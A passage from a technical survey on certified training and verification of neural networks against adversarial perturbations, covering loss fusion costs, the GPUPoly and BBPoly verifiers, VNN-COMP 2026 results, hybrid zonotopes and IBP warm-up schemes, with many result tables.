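| Tiny ImageNet, ResNeXt | 93 s, 4.3 GB | 191 s, 7.1 GB | out of memory | 338 s, 11.7 GB |

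The batch size was 256 for CIFAR-10. For Tiny ImageNet, the paper gives the batch size as 100 in one place and 256 in another, but only 100 is consistent with its other measurements, in which the largest batch for the fused WideResNet was 110.

Fused training took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as IBP and 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. It needed 1.5 to 1.7 times as much memory as IBP. Unfused training ran in only two of the eight cases, both on CIFAR-10, and the ResNeXt nearly filled the memory of all four GPUs.

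These measurements confirm that fusion removes the factor K. The ratio of fused training time to IBP training time barely changed between ten classes and 200, going from 1.50 to 1.46 for the plain convolutional network, from 1.67 to 1.61 for the DenseNet and from 1.72 to 1.77 for the ResNeXt. If the extra time had grown in proportion to the number of classes, fused training on Tiny ImageNet would have taken more than ten times as long as IBP.

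The ratios apply only to epochs that compute linear bounds. Xu and colleagues follow the CROWN-IBP schedule, so they train with IBP alone once ε has reached its target. Since ε rises for only 800 of 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 400 of 800 on Tiny ImageNet, the slowdown over a whole training run, relative to IBP, is smaller than the ratios in the table. For the DenseNet on Tiny ImageNet, the 400 fused epochs still take about 57 hours at 514 seconds each, compared with 35 hours for the same number of IBP epochs.

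### Time at the largest possible batch size

A fixed batch size favours the methods that need more memory. Ordinary training of the DenseNet on CIFAR-10 uses less than 7 GB of the 44 GB available at a batch size of 256, and the GPUs could process many more images at once. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurements with the largest batch that each method could fit. The table gives the time per epoch, with the batch size in brackets:

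| Dataset and network | Ordinary | IBP | Unfused | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer CNN | 7.6 s (9,500) | 11 s (3,000) | 47 s (600) | 28 s (1,700) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 9.2 s (2,500) | 37 s (800) | 187 s (150) | 75 s (400) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 12 s (3,000) | 38 s (1,000) | 237 s (160) | 66 s (550) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 6.8 s (4,000) | 20 s (1,200) | 130 s (260) | 44 s (700) |
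| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer CNN | 22 s (3,600) | 57 s (1,100) | 4,344 s (12) | 98 s (600) |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet | 51 s (800) | 224 s (240) | out of memory | 475 s (120) |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 98 s (600) | 371 s (200) | out of memory | 605 s (110) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNeXt | 22 s (3,200) | 59 s (900) | 5,581 s (12) | 119 s (500) |

Fused training now takes 3.7 to 9.4 times as long as ordinary training and 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as IBP. The fused method did not slow down. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, its time per epoch fell from 91 to 75 seconds, but the time for ordinary training fell from 22 to 9 seconds, which raised the ratio from 4.1 to 8.1. Ordinary training stores the least per image, so it can use the largest batches and gains the most from them.

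People would not necessarily train with such batches, since Kaulen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that larger batches made certified training perform worse. They still used batches of 512 images to make good use of their GPUs. The second table therefore compares how many images each method can process per second on given hardware, while the first is closer to the extra time a user would notice when switching methods at a typical batch size.

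The largest batches also make it possible to time some of the unfused runs that had run out of memory. On Tiny ImageNet, fusion was 44 times faster for the plain convolutional network and 47 times faster for the ResNeXt. For the convolutional network, 400 epochs with linear bounds would take 20 days without fusion and 11 hours with it. Without fusion, the DenseNet and the wide residual network did not fit in memory even with one image per GPU. On CIFAR-10, where fusion replaces only nine rows, it was 1.6 to 3.6 times faster.

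The *Examples* page of auto_LiRPA gives a speed-up of about 50 times for loss fusion and describes it as essential for certified training with linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet and the 1,000-class ImageNet. This speed-up applies to datasets with many classes, not to CIFAR-10.

### What "the same complexity as IBP" means

Xu and colleagues describe loss fusion as the first way to compute a tight linear bound with the same asymptotic complexity as a plain pass and IBP. This is correct for their method, but it depends on several assumptions.

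The inner-layer bounds have to come from IBP, or from something that takes no more computation, because fusion shortens only the final pass from the output. With full backward bounds, fusing ten outputs in the six-layer example would reduce the total computation by only about 0.2%. Using forward linear bounds for the inner layers would add a factor of D_x, the number of inputs that may change. "Tight" therefore describes the relaxations in the last pass, whose lines still depend on loose IBP intervals.

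The graph must also end in a single number, and every operation leading to it needs a relaxation. Cross-entropy meets both conditions. A network that generates an image has thousands of outputs, so fusion helps there only if the training objective combines them into one loss.

O(r) also omits constant factors. IBP takes about two plain passes and the fused backward pass about one more, so by operation count, fused training should take 1.4 times as long as IBP and 2.8 times as long as ordinary training. The measured ratios at a fixed batch size start near these values and rise to 1.8 and 4.8. These ratios are consistent with the asymptotic claim, which is only that such factors do not grow with the width, the depth or the number of classes. Fused training can still raise the GPU bill to 1.8 times that of IBP.

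Fusion removes the number of classes K as a multiplier of the whole network's computation, but r still depends on K because it includes the last layer. That layer's weight matrix has one row per class, and both a plain pass and the fused pass must multiply by it. With 1,000 classes and 512 neurons in the layer before the output, as in the 7-layer convolutional network, the matrix has about half a million weights. Convolutional layers normally take far more operations than multiplying by a matrix of that size.

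These counts also rely on the usual assumption about how much computation it takes to propagate backward through an operation. Common activations and convolutions satisfy it here because a single row has the same shape as an ordinary gradient.

### Why certification still needs the margins

Loss fusion applies only to training. A certificate requires a positive lower bound on every margin, and one bound on the loss usually cannot provide that.

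A single row can certify the image in one case, when the loss bound is below log 2 (about 0.69). S̄ is then below 2, so the terms exp(−m_j) add up to less than 1. Each term is therefore below 1, which means every margin is positive.

Many robust images fail this test because the loss adds up contributions from all rival classes, whereas the prediction changes only if at least one rival overtakes the true class. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network keeps all nine margins at 0.5 or more throughout the box, and one permitted image brings them all to exactly 0.5. The prediction is robust, but S reaches 1 + 9 × 0.61 = 6.5 at that image. No valid upper bound on S can be lower, so even a perfect fused bound would leave the prediction uncertified. If all margins are equal, they must exceed log 9, or about 2.2, to pass the test with ten classes, and log 199, or about 5.3, with 200 classes.

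The amount of computation the margins add to certification depends on the bounds. IBP produces intervals for all the margins in the same forward pass, so its complexity stays at O(r). Lyu and colleagues note that researchers usually verified IBP and CROWN-IBP networks this way, and Xu and colleagues did the same for their image classifiers. A backward linear pass needs one row per rival class, which brings the complexity back to O(Kr).

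Bounding every margin separately takes much less computation after training than during it. Tiny ImageNet has 10,000 test images with 199 margins each, which makes about 2 million rows. Fused training computes one row per image in each epoch, or 40 million rows for 100,000 images over 400 epochs, and unfused training would compute about 8 billion. If the margins do not all fit in memory, a program can process them in small groups. It can also skip misclassified images, and it can stop working on an image as soon as one margin's lower bound is not positive, unless it has a tighter method to try next.

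## Using sparsity and blocks to certify large trained networks

Computing full backward bounds is more practical after training than during it, but in a large convolutional network the full coefficient matrices, which are mostly zeros, are still too big. GPUPoly, a 2021 verifier by Müller and colleagues, computes the same bounds as DeepPoly but skips the zeros and many of the neurons. BBPoly, also from 2021, shortens each backward pass by skipping whole blocks of layers, which loosens the bounds.

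### Coefficients inside a growing window

A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from a small window of the previous layer, so its row has nonzero coefficients only there. Each neuron in that window has its own input window, so the backward pass reaches a slightly larger region with each layer it crosses. Müller and colleagues call this region the neuron's dependence set.

Suppose the region is W neurons wide, and the next convolution has filters of width f and stride s (the number of positions the filter moves between neighbouring outputs). The W neurons read windows that start s positions apart. The last window starts (W − 1)s positions after the first and extends for f positions, so the new width is

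(W − 1)s + f.

Take three layers on grids of 6 × 6, 5 × 5 and 3 × 3, with two channels each. A 2 × 2 filter connects the first layer to the second, and a 3 × 3 filter connects the second to the third, both with stride 1. A backward pass from one neuron in the last layer starts with W = 1:

- Crossing the 3 × 3 convolution gives (1 − 1) × 1 + 3 = 3.
- Crossing the 2 × 2 convolution gives (3 − 1) × 1 + 2 = 4.

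A convolution uses every input channel, so the neuron depends on 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 of the 50 neurons in the middle layer and on 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 of the 72 in the first.

The window's position also follows from a short formula. Without padding, its corner is the neuron's position multiplied by the strides of all the layers crossed so far. GPUPoly can therefore store just the coefficients inside each window, without an index for each one. All windows for a layer are the same size, so the rows pack into a smaller matrix with no gaps, which suits a GPU. The CPU version of DeepPoly also skips zeros, but it stores an index with every coefficient, and that irregular layout is hard to process in parallel.

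The saving is largest near the start of a pass. Consider again a layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, preceded by layers of the same size with 3 × 3 filters. The table shows the packed matrix for all 65,536 neurons, at four bytes per coefficient and ignoring the image borders, which cut some windows short:

| Convolutions crossed | Window | Coefficients per neuron | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
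| 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 0.15 GB |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 1,600 | 0.42 GB |
| 4 | 9 × 9 | 5,184 | 1.4 GB |
| 8 | 17 × 17 | 18,496 | 4.8 GB |
| 16 | whole grid | 65,536 | 17 GB |

Packing reduces the arithmetic in the same way. Crossing the second convolution takes about 330,000 operations per neuron, compared with 38 million for a row covering the whole layer. After 16 convolutions the window is as large as the image, and packing saves nothing. Passes from the deepest layers of a residual network therefore gain least from it.

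In a residual block, GPUPoly follows both branches separately and adds their coefficients at the block's input. The two packed matrices usually differ in size. A skip connection leaves the window unchanged, but two 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 1 widen it by four. If the window is 1 × 1 at the block's output, the convolutional branch returns a 5 × 5 window, and GPUPoly has to align the skip connection's coefficient with the centre of that window before adding the two.

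### Skipping neurons and stopping early

GPUPoly's other large saving comes from stable neurons. A narrower interval would not help them, so GPUPoly drops them as soon as it can:

1. It runs IBP through the whole network.
2. At the next ReLU layer, it copies the rows of the unstable neurons into a smaller matrix.
3. It passes this matrix backward. Along the way it regularly computes each neuron's range from the current coefficients and the known intervals of the layer it has reached, and removes the rows of neurons that turn out to be stable.
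4. It updates the IBP intervals of all later layers with the new ranges, then returns to step 2.

Luna also skips neurons that IBP shows to be stable, but the check in step 3 can even end a pass that has already begun. If the remaining rows don't fit in GPU memory, GPUPoly processes them in groups. In the worst case no neuron drops out and GPUPoly does all the work of DeepPoly, plus a negligible amount for the checks.

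### Rounding errors

Computers round the result of nearly every arithmetic operation, so the order of operations can change the final answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. A margin bound that is computed as barely positive may therefore be negative in exact arithmetic, which would make the certificate false.

GPUPoly guards against this by replacing every coefficient with a small interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up after each operation. It also widens every sum slightly to cover the rounding errors that occur when the network itself classifies an image. Using intervals doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. It also rules out the standard matrix libraries, so Müller and colleagues had to write their own matrix multiplication code.

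### Results on residual networks

Müller and colleagues tested six residual networks on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using a V100 GPU with 16 GB of memory. Two networks came from adversarial training with PGD and four from DiffAI, an early method of certified training. The comparison method was IBP+backward:

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Proved by IBP+backward | Proved by GPUPoly | Median time, GPUPoly |
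|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 | 4.0 ms |
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 114 | 260 | 16.5 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

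On the adversarially trained networks, GPUPoly certified about 80% of the correctly classified images, while IBP+backward certified none. IBP intervals grow too quickly in such networks for one linear pass from the output to compensate. On the DiffAI networks, IBP+backward certified between a third and just over half of the correctly classified images, and GPUPoly certified about two thirds or more.

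The table leaves out running times for IBP+backward because they would be misleading. The existing code did not support residual networks, so Müller and colleagues wrote a simple version without batching or other optimisations.

Certification takes 397 seconds for one ResNet18 and 17 milliseconds for the other because they were trained differently. The faster network had certified training, which produces relatively few unstable neurons, even at an ε about 16 times larger. IBP alone shows that most of its neurons are stable, so GPUPoly needs few backward passes. The slower network was trained adversarially and has many unstable neurons, so GPUPoly has to do most of DeepPoly's computation. At 397 seconds per image, certifying the roughly 8,000 correctly classified images in the full CIFAR-10 test set would take more than five weeks on one GPU.

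The short times are medians, and on certifiably trained networks a few images take orders of magnitude longer because early termination fails. The networks are also inaccurate. The ResNet34 misclassified 644 of the 1,000 images, so its certified error was 77.1% even with GPUPoly's bounds. The 34.5-millisecond result shows that full backward bounds can be fast on a network of almost a million neurons if training has already made most of those neurons stable.

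On smaller convolutional networks, where Müller and colleagues could use the original CROWN-IBP code, GPUPoly's tighter bounds helped much more when the test radius was well above the training radius. For a CIFAR-10 network both trained with CROWN-IBP and tested at ε = 8/255, GPUPoly certified 3,298 images and IBP+backward 3,289, with median times of 3.8 and 0.27 milliseconds. For an MNIST network trained at ε = 0.2 and tested at 0.258, GPUPoly certified 7,122 images and IBP+backward 4,071.

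GPUPoly reduced the median time for a normally trained network from 271 seconds, using DeepPoly on a 14-core CPU, to 0.27 seconds, a speedup of about 1,000 times. For a network trained with DiffAI, the time fell from 309 seconds to 4.5 milliseconds, a speedup of 68,000 times. The CPU version always completes its backward passes, so it gains nothing from stable neurons. GPUPoly's early termination probably explains most of the difference between the two speedups.

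### Replacing blocks by summaries

*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) introduced BBPoly, which builds on the CPU version of DeepPoly. BBPoly divides the network into blocks and summarizes each block by giving every neuron at its end a lower and an upper linear function of the block's inputs. These functions come from the backward pass that BBPoly already runs to bound those neurons. When a later backward pass reaches the end of the block, it multiplies its coefficients by the summary and skips to the start of the block. In a residual network, each residual block is a natural unit because the summary then includes the skip connection. For feedforward networks, Zhong and colleagues used blocks of three affine layers.

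Jumping replaces several matrix products by one, but a pass still has to cross every earlier block, so the computation still grows as L²n³. BBPoly has two ways to reduce this to Ln³:

- It can limit the number of steps in each pass, counting a jump as one step. When the pass reaches the limit, it inserts the known intervals of the layer where it has stopped.
- It can combine each summary with those before it, so that the summary becomes a function of the pixels. A pass then runs to the start of its own block and needs one jump to reach the input.

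Pixel summaries resemble the shortened passes of Lyu and colleagues, but the pass stops at a block boundary instead of after a fixed number of layers. Both options are still cubic in the width n. BBPoly also saves memory because it can delete the lines inside a block once the summary is complete.

An example from Zhong and colleagues shows how summaries lose tightness. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let

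a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

q₁ = a₁ + a₂ and q₂ = a₁ − a₂,

o = ReLU(q₁) + ReLU(q₂) + 1.

DeepPoly finds that q₁ is never negative and that q₂ lies in [−2, 2], so o ≤ q₁ + ½q₂ + 2. An ordinary backward pass next substitutes q₁ and q₂, which gives 1.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 2. It then uses the upper lines of a₁ and a₂ and ends with

o ≤ x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4 ≤ 5.5.

The block summary instead contains the finished upper functions q₁ ≤ x₁ + 2 and q₂ ≤ −0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1. Inserting them gives

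o ≤ 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 4.5 ≤ 6.

The true maximum is 5. The summary is looser because it fixed the lines for q₁ and q₂ separately, before their opposing coefficients for a₂ could partly cancel.

### How much BBPoly gains and loses

The loss varied widely between networks. On a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, at ε = 0.01, DeepPoly certified 67 of 100 images, while BBPoly certified 18 with block summaries and 12 with pixel summaries. BBPoly was only slightly faster, taking 3.2 seconds per image with block summaries and 3.1 with pixel summaries, compared with 3.6 for DeepPoly. Using blocks of five layers instead of three raised BBPoly's count to 37, still little more than half of DeepPoly's.

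Results were better on convolutional networks. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.004, block summaries lowered the number of certified images from 46 to 42 and the time from 90 seconds to 41. On the largest MNIST network, DeepPoly and BBPoly each certified 96 images at ε = 0.12, but at ε = 0.16 DeepPoly certified 28 and BBPoly 10. Summaries therefore reduce the number of certified images most when many images are close to the limit of what DeepPoly can prove.

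DeepPoly is very slow on residual networks without a GPU. On Zhong and colleagues' 24-core machine, it took around 29 hours for a single image on the DiffAI-trained ResNet18 at ε = 0.002, and around 41 hours for one image at 8/255. BBPoly with pixel summaries took 22 minutes for the same image at ε = 0.002. For an image at 8/255, BBPoly needed 11.4 GB of memory and DeepPoly needed 20.6 GB.

For the three larger DiffAI networks that Müller and colleagues had used, BBPoly gave these results at ε = 8/255:

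| Network | Correctly classified | Proved, at most four steps | Average time | Proved, pixel summaries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet18 | 41 | 35 | 67 min | 36 | 29 min |
| ResNet18 | 46 | 29 | 54 min | 29 | 16 min |
| ResNet34 | 39 | 21 | 42 min | 22 | 22 min |

Pixel summaries were faster and proved at least as many images. DeepPoly did not finish any image within the three-hour limit, so the number of proofs lost by using summaries cannot be determined from the table. GPUPoly computes the same bounds as DeepPoly, but its results cover 1,000 images instead of 100. GPUPoly proved 64% of the correctly classified images on ResNet34 and 81% on SkipNet18, while BBPoly proved 56% and 88%. BBPoly's higher rate on SkipNet18 cannot come from tighter bounds, so the samples are too small for a reliable comparison.

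Zhong and colleagues suggest combining block summaries with GPUPoly. The gain would probably be small on certifiably trained networks, where GPUPoly already skips most of the passes. It could be larger on adversarially trained networks, where certification takes hundreds of seconds per image.

### Verifiers in 2026

Current tools have adopted the packed layout in some form. LeCates and Wu ran both Luna and auto_LiRPA in their default mode, which combines ordinary matrices with "patches". A patch holds only the coefficients inside a neuron's window, much like a packed row in GPUPoly. Both tools use a heuristic to switch between the two layouts, which makes sense because the windows eventually grow to cover the whole layer. In 2026, nnenum's developers also reduced the memory that this CPU tool, which is based on star sets, uses for convolutions, and added some support for residual connections.

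The best verifiers now compute bounds repeatedly. They first optimise the slopes, and each step repeats the whole analysis. Luna does this separately for lower and upper bounds. If the result is still inconclusive, many tools use branch and bound, which splits an unstable ReLU into two cases, nonnegative input and nonpositive input, so that the ReLU is linear in each. The tool bounds both cases and continues splitting where necessary. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so any computation saved in one backward pass is saved many times over.

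Another way to use extra computation is to bound several neurons jointly, which avoids the limit on single-neuron relaxations. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) do this for only a few neurons, chosen with the same heuristics used to decide where to split. Their version of the Marabou verifier solved 49% more queries than the standard one and took 17% less time. They tested only fully connected MNIST networks, so the results give no evidence about large residual networks.

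The annual competition VNN-COMP compares complete tools on hardware of equal price. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 benchmark sets in the regular track, compared with 8 teams and 16 regular sets in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, α,β-CROWN, which combines auto_LiRPA's linear bounds with branch and bound, came first. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second, and PyRAT came third. The top eight tools all ran on machines with a GPU.

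SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how well linear bounds can perform on their own. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and stops without an answer if all three are inconclusive. It came ninth using only a CPU.

The competition's main residual networks are moderate in size:

| Benchmark | Classes | Residual blocks | Convolutional layers | Parameters | Images |
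|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, medium and large | 100 | 8 | 17 and 19 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 per network |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 8 | 17 | 3.6 million | 200 |

Each image has a time limit of 100 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and removed every image that plain CROWN can certify, so the benchmarks test what slope optimisation and branch and bound add to full backward bounds. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 cases have known adversarial examples, which can expose a tool that issues false certificates. The overall ranking combines all benchmarks with equal weight, so it does not show which tool is best on residual networks.

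Both benchmarks reuse networks from the 2022 competition, so they don't show that verifiers can now handle larger residual networks. Existing DeepPoly implementations handled nothing larger than a ResNet34 in the 2026 tests by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues. VNN-COMP also includes VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters but no skip connections. Its 18 test cases range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Single-pixel changes are much easier to bound because they leave most of the intervals in the early layers at a single point.

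Rounding errors remain a problem for most tools. PyRAT's developers claim that its floating-point arithmetic is sound, but only on CPUs. Since 2026, the competition has applied a stricter rule under which a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no numerical tolerance when the organisers run the network. This check also uses rounded arithmetic, so Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary can still depend on numerical details.

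### Which savings help training

Packing convolutional coefficients would also make full backward bounds more efficient in training, because it changes neither the bounds nor their gradients, but memory remains the obstacle. For one layer of 65,536 neurons, the packed matrices after one, two and three convolutions take a total of 1.4 GB per image for the lower bounds alone. Storing them to compute the gradient takes about 180 GB for a batch of 128 images, and this covers only the start of the backward bounding passes from that layer.

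IBP+backward gains almost nothing from packing. Its only backward pass starts at the output, where the fully connected layers connect to every neuron in the last convolutional layer, so from the start the rows have no zeros to skip.

Early termination also normally leaves the gradient of the margin bound unchanged, since it skips only passes that cannot change a line. But the running time varies greatly between images. If 2% of the images need long passes, a batch of 128 has a 92% chance of containing at least one, and the whole batch has to wait for it. The low median certification times would therefore be a poor guide to the speed of training.

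Block summaries also reduce arithmetic in training, but most of their memory saving disappears. BBPoly deletes the lines inside a block after summarizing it, but training uses those lines again to compute the gradient, so it would have to store or recompute them.

Training doesn't need interval coefficients to account for rounding errors, since only the final certificate has to be valid. Leaving them out halves the memory and would make it possible to use standard matrix libraries, which compute gradients automatically. GPUPoly's matrix product would need extra code to compute gradients. Luna builds its bounds from Torch operations, so it gets gradients automatically and uses them to optimise the slopes.

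## Results of certified training on residual and dense networks

Loss fusion made it practical to train residual and densely connected networks with linear bounds, so researchers could test whether these bounds lead to lower certified errors than IBP. Researchers had already done certified training on large residual networks, using a method that adds a few linear terms to interval bounds.

### Hybrid zonotopes

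Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, describe each neuron by a hybrid zonotope:

value = c + bβ + E₁e₁ + … + Eₘeₘ.

Here c is the midpoint of the neuron's interval, and β and every e can take any value between −1 and 1. Each neuron has its own β, but all neurons share e₁ to eₘ. With m = 0 the method is IBP. Each shared term adds one number per neuron, so computation grows roughly in proportion to m, much as the computation for forward linear bounds grows with the number of inputs that may change.

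Shared terms can cancel, as they can when a backward pass merges coefficients. If a residual block adds −0.5x to its input x = e₁, with e₁ in [−1, 1], the sum is 0.5e₁ and its exact interval is [−0.5, 0.5]. IBP gives [−1.5, 1.5] because it bounds the two terms separately.

The network's designer controls m with "abstract layers", which change the bounds but not the network's output. A correlation layer turns the private term bβ of each selected neuron into a new shared term. A decorrelation layer removes shared terms by adding the absolute values of their coefficients to b. In one arrangement for ResNet-Tiny, a 12-layer wide residual network, the bounds start with 32 shared terms at the pixels. Eight remain after the first convolution, four after the first block and none after the second. Ten new ones appear before the fully connected layers.

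Training at this depth also needed a different loss. With a schedule like that of Gowal and colleagues, an 18-layer network called SkipNet-18 ended at 10.2% accuracy, about chance for ten classes. Training worked when Mirman and colleagues bounded smaller boxes around random points in the permitted region and gradually enlarged the boxes. In most of the best runs, they also trained on adversarial examples.

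The best results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were:

| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Time per epoch | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 18 million | 303 s | 59.8% | 76.8% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 15 million | 260 s | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 15 million | 233 s | 67.7% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-Large | 640,000 | 66 million | 527 s | 61.9% | 97.0% |
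| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 25 million | 176 s | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 748,000 | 727 s | 63.6% | 78.1% |

ResNet-Large was trained for only 100 epochs because each epoch took so long. DenseNet-100 was too large to certify with zonotopes, so its certified error was calculated using intervals.

These networks were far larger than earlier ones with certified training, but their size did not lower the certified error. In the same paper, a plain convolutional network with 4,852 neurons had a certified error of 75.1%, lower than that of every network in the table, and one with 230,000 neurons had a certified error of 72.8%.

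The table also gives little evidence about tighter bounds in deep networks. SkipNet-18, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 were trained with intervals up to a single abstract layer, placed before the last linear layer to make the linear layer exact. Mirman and colleagues tested the effect of more shared terms on ResNet-Tiny with four training schemes. The percentage of images certified rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points in three schemes and fell by 0.4 points in the fourth, and an epoch took 1.7 to 2 times as long.

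### IBP+backward on four architectures

Xu and colleagues trained each of their four networks twice with the same settings, once with IBP and once with fused IBP+backward. The allowed perturbation was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on the other datasets:

| Dataset and network | Clean error, IBP | Clean error, IBP+backward | Certified error, IBP | Certified error, IBP+backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
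| CIFAR-10, 7-layer CNN | 57.95% | 53.71% | 69.56% | 66.62% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 57.21% | 56.03% | 69.59% | 67.57% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 58.07% | 53.89% | 70.04% | 67.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 56.32% | 53.85% | 70.41% | 68.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer CNN | 78.54% | 78.42% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet | 78.40% | 77.96% | 86.87% | 85.44% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 73.54% | 72.18% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
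| Tiny ImageNet, ResNeXt | 78.94% | 78.58% | 87.70% | 86.95% |
| 64×64 ImageNet, WideResNet | 84.04% | 83.77% | 93.87% | 91.27% |

IBP+backward has lower clean and certified error than IBP in every row. It lowers certified error by 2.0 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on Tiny ImageNet. The ImageNet row is a weaker comparison, because its IBP result comes from a paper by Gowal and colleagues and the two training runs differed in more than the bounds. In that row, the certified share of test images is 6.1% with IBP and 8.7% with IBP+backward.

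On CIFAR-10, IBP+backward also lowered the error under PGD attack by 2.7 to 3.4 points, so these networks probably became more robust. On Tiny ImageNet, the PGD errors barely changed (79.40% with IBP and 79.48% with IBP+backward for the wide residual network), so most of the improvement there comes from the networks being easier to certify.

On CIFAR-10, the plain convolutional network had the lowest certified error. On Tiny ImageNet, the wide residual network was best, three points ahead of the plain one. The networks also differ in width, depth and number of parameters, so the table cannot isolate the effect of skip or dense connections.

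Xu and colleagues also trained a one-layer Transformer, which has skip connections, to classify the sentiment of sentences in which up to six words may be replaced by synonyms. Over five runs, they certified an average of 76.6% of the test sentences after IBP training and 77.4% after IBP+backward training, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2 points.

### Linear bounds only while ε rises

Training on images had three phases. The first phase used unperturbed images. The second followed the CROWN-IBP schedule, with β falling to zero as ε rose to its target. The last used pure IBP at the full ε.

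| Dataset | Unperturbed images | ε rising | Pure IBP | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 800 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100 | 400 | 300 | 800 |
| 64×64 ImageNet | 100 | 80 | 60 | 240 |

(The paper gives 200 epochs for the first CIFAR-10 phase and 500 for the last Tiny ImageNet phase, but these exceed its own totals. The table uses the numbers that add up.)

ε grew exponentially for the first 40% of the middle phase and linearly after that. Since β followed the same schedule in reverse, the linear bounds had half the weight when ε was halfway to its target and none once it got there. The target was 10% larger than the ε used for testing. Xu and colleagues then measured all certified errors with IBP.

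The final epochs and the certificates therefore did not use the linear bounds. The IBP networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet followed the same schedule, so the difference must come from the networks' weights at the start of the last phase. IBP is loosest early in training, when linear bounds give a more useful loss. By the end, both methods were training for small IBP bounds, but the network that started with linear bounds reached a better solution.

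### A shorter warm-up for IBP

If linear bounds help mainly by giving IBP a better start, another way to improve it might work as well. Shi, Wang and colleagues took this approach in 2021 in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. They describe the long warm-up (all epochs before ε reaches its target) as a compute-heavy search for a better initialisation. Their method uses only IBP and changes the initial weights, the placement of batch normalisation and the loss during the warm-up.

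The initial weights determine how fast the intervals widen. An affine layer multiplies the vector of interval widths by |W|. If each neuron has n inputs and the weights are independent, the average width grows by a factor of n·E|w|, where E|w| is the average absolute weight. A ReLU then halves the average width. This follows from symmetry: if positive and negative weights are equally likely, a neuron is as likely to have the interval [l, u] as [−u, −l], and after the ReLU the widths of these two intervals add up to u − l. Each layer with its ReLU therefore multiplies the average width by

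(n/2)·E|w|.

Standard initialisations use weights of order 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs per neuron, because the positive and negative terms in an ordinary signal partly cancel. Interval widths add up without cancelling, so they grow by a factor of order √n per layer. For the common Xavier initialisation, the factor is √n/4, which is 6 for a convolution with 576 inputs per neuron and 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768. The product of these factors over the six hidden layers of the 7-layer CNN is about 150,000.

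Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes E|w| equal to 2/n and keeps the average width the same from layer to layer.

Residual networks need a correction to their initialization because adding the skip connection to the output of a branch also adds their bound widths. If both have the same average width, it doubles at every block and grows 1,024-fold over ten blocks. Halving the initial weights that follow each addition corrects this. A dense block should not need the correction, since concatenation leaves each width unchanged and the formula already accounts for the larger n, but Shi and colleagues did not train a DenseNet.

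IBP training tends to kill neurons, because a dead neuron has an output interval of zero width, and this leaves less of the network available for classification. Batch normalisation keeps more neurons active by centring the inputs of each ReLU on zero. Earlier networks lacked it in some layers, so Shi and colleagues added it after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the output. In the 7-layer CNN, with their other changes in place, this lowered the share of dead neurons from 91% to 76% and raised the share of always-active ones from 7% to 21%.

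During the warm-up, the loss has two extra terms. One penalises any layer whose average interval width is more than twice that of the input. The other compares the active and dead neurons' contributions to the mean and variance of the interval midpoints in each layer, and penalises the layer if one contribution is more than twice the other. The weight on both terms falls to zero as ε reaches its target, like the weight on the linear bounds in IBP+backward.

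### Certified errors with short schedules

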